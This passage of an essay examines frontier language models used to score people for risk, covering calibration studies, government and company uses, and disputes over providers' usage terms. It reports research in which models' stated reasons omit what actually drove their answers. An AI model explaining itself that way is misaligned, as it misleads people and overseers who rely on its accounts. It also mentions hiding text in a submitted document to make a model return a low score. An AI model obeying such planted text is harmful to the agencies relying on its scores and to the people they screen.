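Later tests had similar results. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models often rank people well but give scores that are consistently too high or consistently too low. A model's confidence could help identify its unreliable answers, but mostly on tasks it was already good at. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) measured how seven open models express likelihood in words. A small version of the R1 model scored 0.96 for consistency but only 0.18 for calibration. A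 person who reran her file on such a model might get the same wrong answer every time.

Frontier models did much better in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), where they predicted how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tests. Their average calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. But the prompts gave the models a lot of evidence by including other agents' results on the same test. A border agency could similarly add the outcomes for similar travellers to each prompt, but only if it had checked enough of them to know the outcomes, which is the selective labels problem again.

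None of these four studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on files about people, so the error rates they report are probably out of date. Cruz and colleagues think some outcome data will always be needed to find out which model works for which task. An authority that chose a language model because it had no such data could not tell whether the model's scores were any good.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

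A language model will write an explanation for its score on request, which Rotterdam's model could not do. An officer may well find a fluent paragraph about a one-way ticket and a short stay more convincing than a score of 0.8 alone. But the model generates that paragraph the way it generates any other text, and the paragraph might not describe what produced the score.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using a method close to risk scoring. They gave models ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups, with weak evidence pointing to one of them, and asked which one had done something wrong. Then they changed the evidence to point to the other person. Sometimes the model accused the same person both times, citing the evidence when it fitted and discounting it when it didn't, without mentioning the stereotype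 that evidently decided its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar test on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Newer models have replaced all of these, and neither study involved a real risk score.

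An evaluator can still test a stated reason. If the explanation cites the one-way ticket, she can change it to a return ticket and run the file again. If the score stays the same, the ticket was not the reason. An operator that passed the explanation on to the scored person without testing it might breach the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case, which entitles people to an account of the procedure the company actually applied.

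### What governments are known to do

Government records from 2025 and 2026 show language models sorting and summarising files about people, but they do not show any government using one to assign risk scores to a whole population.

The clearest American record is *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of its AI systems. Since 2 May 2025, a Palantir tool has used commercial language models to process tips that the public sends to ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. A model briefly summarizes each tip and recommends a case category from a fixed list, so that staff can act sooner on urgent categories. The model sorts tips rather than people, but a tip usually names somebody, and that person is unlikely to know that anyone reported her or which category the model suggested.

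The department rates this tool as not high-impact. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), a use is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, and 35 of the department's law enforcement uses met that test in 2025. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, extracts addresses from arrest records and warrants to help officers find people. According to the US Department of Homeland Security's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the department first presumed this use to be high-impact and then decided it was not. An official can always argue that a model that only summarises or extracts information is not the basis for any decision, even if nobody reads the original file afterwards.

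In Britain, the evidence comes mainly from campaigners. Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026) lists AI tools in the immigration system that summarise asylum interviews, prioritise cases for enforcement and mark possible sham marriages with a red or green light. The group does not establish that the last two use language models. Officials often refused its information requests on grounds of national security. Pete Wishart, a member of parliament who wrote a foreword, criticised the Home Office for not telling asylum applicants when it uses AI on their cases. If a summary leaves out the date of an arrest, the applicant is the person most likely to notice, but only if she sees the summary.

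Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial evidence reveals concerted effort to deport noncitizens for their political speech* lists two State Department cables from early 2025 that document visa vetting, one called "Catch and Revoke" and one on checking applicants' social media. The use of AI to monitor visa holders' posts is an allegation, made in a lawsuit that three unions brought in October 2025. The Intercept (2025) and EFF, whose lawyers are involved in the case, have described the suit. In May 2026 the unions were still arguing that they had standing to sue, which the claimants in *Clapper* failed to establish.

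*US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026) reports that a news site had seen a memo on plans to extend social media checks to foreign journalists, but the State Department would not confirm the details. *US plans AI push for visa processing* (IANS, 2026) reports that the homeland security secretary told lawmakers of a coming AI overhaul of visa processing, which he presented as a way to speed up approvals.

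Intelligence work is the hardest for outsiders to examine. A federal court found that US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The public does not know whether any of them has used it to rate individuals.

### AI companies scoring their own users

The best-documented case of frontier AI companies scoring large populations is the scoring of their own customers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18 and screens conversations for signs of violence and other misuse. It has announced both practices, so they are shallow secrets, but users can find out more about one than the other.

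| What could stay hidden | Age prediction | Screening for violence and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Public |
| Rule | OpenAI names the kinds of signal, but not their weights | OpenAI names the kinds of tool, but not the thresholds |
| The user's own result | An age category in the account settings | Not shown |
| Action that followed | An email and a prompt when an adult account moves to the teen version | A ban is obvious; OpenAI "may" give reasons |

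OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the signals used to predict age include general conversation topics, the times of day an account is used, and how long it has existed. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the teen restrictions, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). This policy knowingly accepts that some adults will be restricted by mistake. An adult can correct the mistake by sending a selfie or identity document to an outside company, and OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

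That is better than anything travellers had under ATS, and it works because users can prove the disputed fact. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults wrongly placed in the teen version saw the check as an invasion of privacy. Neither page gives the share of adults that OpenAI misclassifies.

A suspicion of violence is much harder to disprove, because it concerns what somebody intends. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools, including reasoning models, flag accounts at scale, and trained staff then examine the conversation in context. OpenAI can ban the user or, if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, notify the police. Users can appeal. However, in *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI says only that it "may notify" people of enforcement action. It doesn't promise to tell users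 when reviewers clear them or give their names to the police.

One case shows how a company can revise such a system after a mistake. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company's automated system had flagged the account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it in June 2025, but did not think it met the standard for telling the police. OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria and would now refer the same account. The company discovered the perpetrator's second account only after the name became public.

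The change may be right, but the evidence that prompted it could only have favored more reporting. An attack makes a missed case public, while a report on a harmless user stays hidden unless that person finds out and complains. As a hypothetical example, if a service has 500 million users and its tools wrongly flag one in 10,000, reviewers would have to clear 50,000 innocent people. If they wrongly referred 1% of them, police would receive 500 mistaken reports.

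### What providers forbid and what they can see

Providers' terms of use could in principle protect people whom a client scores. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, tested how much protection such terms give. The facts come from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

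Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued for keeping the surveillance restriction because existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and because Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

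The department held that no supplier should have a veto over it. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that overly restricted models might fail during military operations. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

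Neither side disputed that the ban on mass surveillance was purely contractual, and this is the more important finding for the people an agency might score. Anthropic could not enforce the ban technically or directly see how the department used the model. A monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each of the department's prompts, but Anthropic could not see those scores. If an official had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak or a lawsuit, like everyone else. The ban also covered only Americans, so it did not protect a Finnish passenger.

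Other providers' limits are no easier for outsiders to rely on. An October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as migration, policing, credit and employment. Michigan's 44% reversal rate for findings that passed through an investigator suggests that human review is a weak safeguard by itself. According to Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff in March 2026 that they do not get to weigh in on particular military operations. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with four AI companies (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

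Providers see more of what ordinary customers do. OpenAI, for example, analyses content and behaviour on its services. A company could notice a client who fed it thousands of personal files, but it might not object. In one unverified complaint, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reports losing an account after pasting in job applicants' CVs to screen them for security jobs. If the complaint is accurate, the software reacted to the hacking terms in the CVs, not to the screening. The applicants presumably knew about neither the screening nor the deactivation.

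Unlike conventional classifiers, frontier models can also refuse requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Refusals might stop a careless official, but a government can buy a more compliant version.

### The earlier obstacles, one at a time

People are even less likely to know about the system when a frontier model does the scoring. A register lists what officials recognise as a system, and they may not count a sentence typed into a general-purpose tool. The reporters who exposed Rotterdam's model asked for code, input lists and a model file. Someone investigating a language model would need to ask for the instruction, the name and date of the model version, and the settings. An office that kept none of these could truthfully answer that it held no records.

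Facts that only the scored person knows matter as much as before, and a language model adds a new kind of error to those already in the file, because its summary can be wrong even when every source document is right. One improvement is that a language model can take in explanations. Smart Check could count the addresses on an applicant's file but could not use the reason behind them. A language model can process a letter explaining that the applicant spent a year sleeping on friends' sofas, if somebody asks the applicant to write one.

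Investigators can still wrongly confirm cases when a frontier model does the scoring. A model that has not been trained on their findings at least does not learn from their past mistakes, as a classifier fitted to those findings would. But an investigator who first reads a persuasive paragraph about why someone is guilty may be more likely to confirm it. Missed cases also remain invisible.

Auditors can easily run altered copies of a file through a language model, as the reporters did in Rotterdam, because they don't have to rebuild anything. But the authority usually cannot give them the model's internal values, which only the provider has and which Goyal, Cen and Ho found necessary for detecting faked answers. An audit also goes out of date when the provider changes the model, since a finding of no bias in one version is weak evidence about the next.

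A frontier model makes it a little easier for a few people to take part on others' behalf. Twelve travellers can argue about a one-sentence instruction more readily than about 500 decision trees, and they might object at once if it mentions religion. But they could approve an instruction that looks harmless and works badly, so they would also need to see its results for a range of invented passengers.

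People may get slightly better legal notice, at least on paper. ATS's hand-written rules might have fallen outside the AI Act, but a language model plainly counts as AI, so the Act's duty to inform people would apply if the use is on its list. In court, the evidence would be spread across more organisations. For ICE's tip tool, the agency has the tips, Palantir supplies the software and other companies made the models. The EU's Court of Justice wants judges to be able to examine the program that screens air passengers, but an authority that rents a model doesn't have the program to hand over.

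Missing records are the easiest of these problems to solve. The Dutch tax authority could not tell some 15,500 people why they were on its list because it no longer had a record of the reasons. The 50 million short files and answers in the cost example come to about 112.5 billion tokens, or roughly 450 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A law could therefore require operators to keep every prompt and answer at little expense.

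A frontier model makes the score easier to game, especially for an evader with access to the same model. Even if the operator has disclosed nothing, the evader can guess at the instruction given to the model and test a thousand versions of his own file for a few dollars, so secrecy gives only limited protection. He can also hide text in a document he submits, telling the model to return a low score.

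### Rerunning one's own file

Frontier models are cheap to run, which also helps an innocent person. If an operator disclosed its instruction and the exact model version, and sent her the file as the model received it, she could score the file herself. Nobody scored by Rotterdam could have done this without the city's model and a programmer.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so she should run it many times. At the lower price in the cost example, 100 runs would cost about 25 cents. Suppose the model flagged her in 30 of them. Allowing for chance, its underlying rate of flagging her would be between about 21% and 39%. She could then show a court that the model would usually not flag the same file, which is strong evidence against a decision based on the flag. If the model flagged her every time, she would know only that the result was repeatable.

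She could then change one fact at a time. If changing her nationality or correcting a wrong date brought the score below the threshold, she would have the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case, without having to trust the operator. Campaigners could do the same with thousands of invented profiles and compare the scores by group, and they would not first have to rebuild the model as La Quadrature du Net did.

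Rerunning the model on her file shows her how it responds, but not how often its flags are right, because only the operator records the outcomes. The method fails if the agency uses a version that the public can't buy, such as one of the Claude models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. She also has to send a company her file, which may include health or police records.

Disclosing the instruction would help evaders too, so an operator would probably want to wait until it had changed the rule. But providers withdraw old models, so the right to rerun a file would last only as long as the provider kept that version available. A claimant who learned of her score after five years, as many Dutch taxpayers did, might have the instruction and the file but find that nobody could still run the model.
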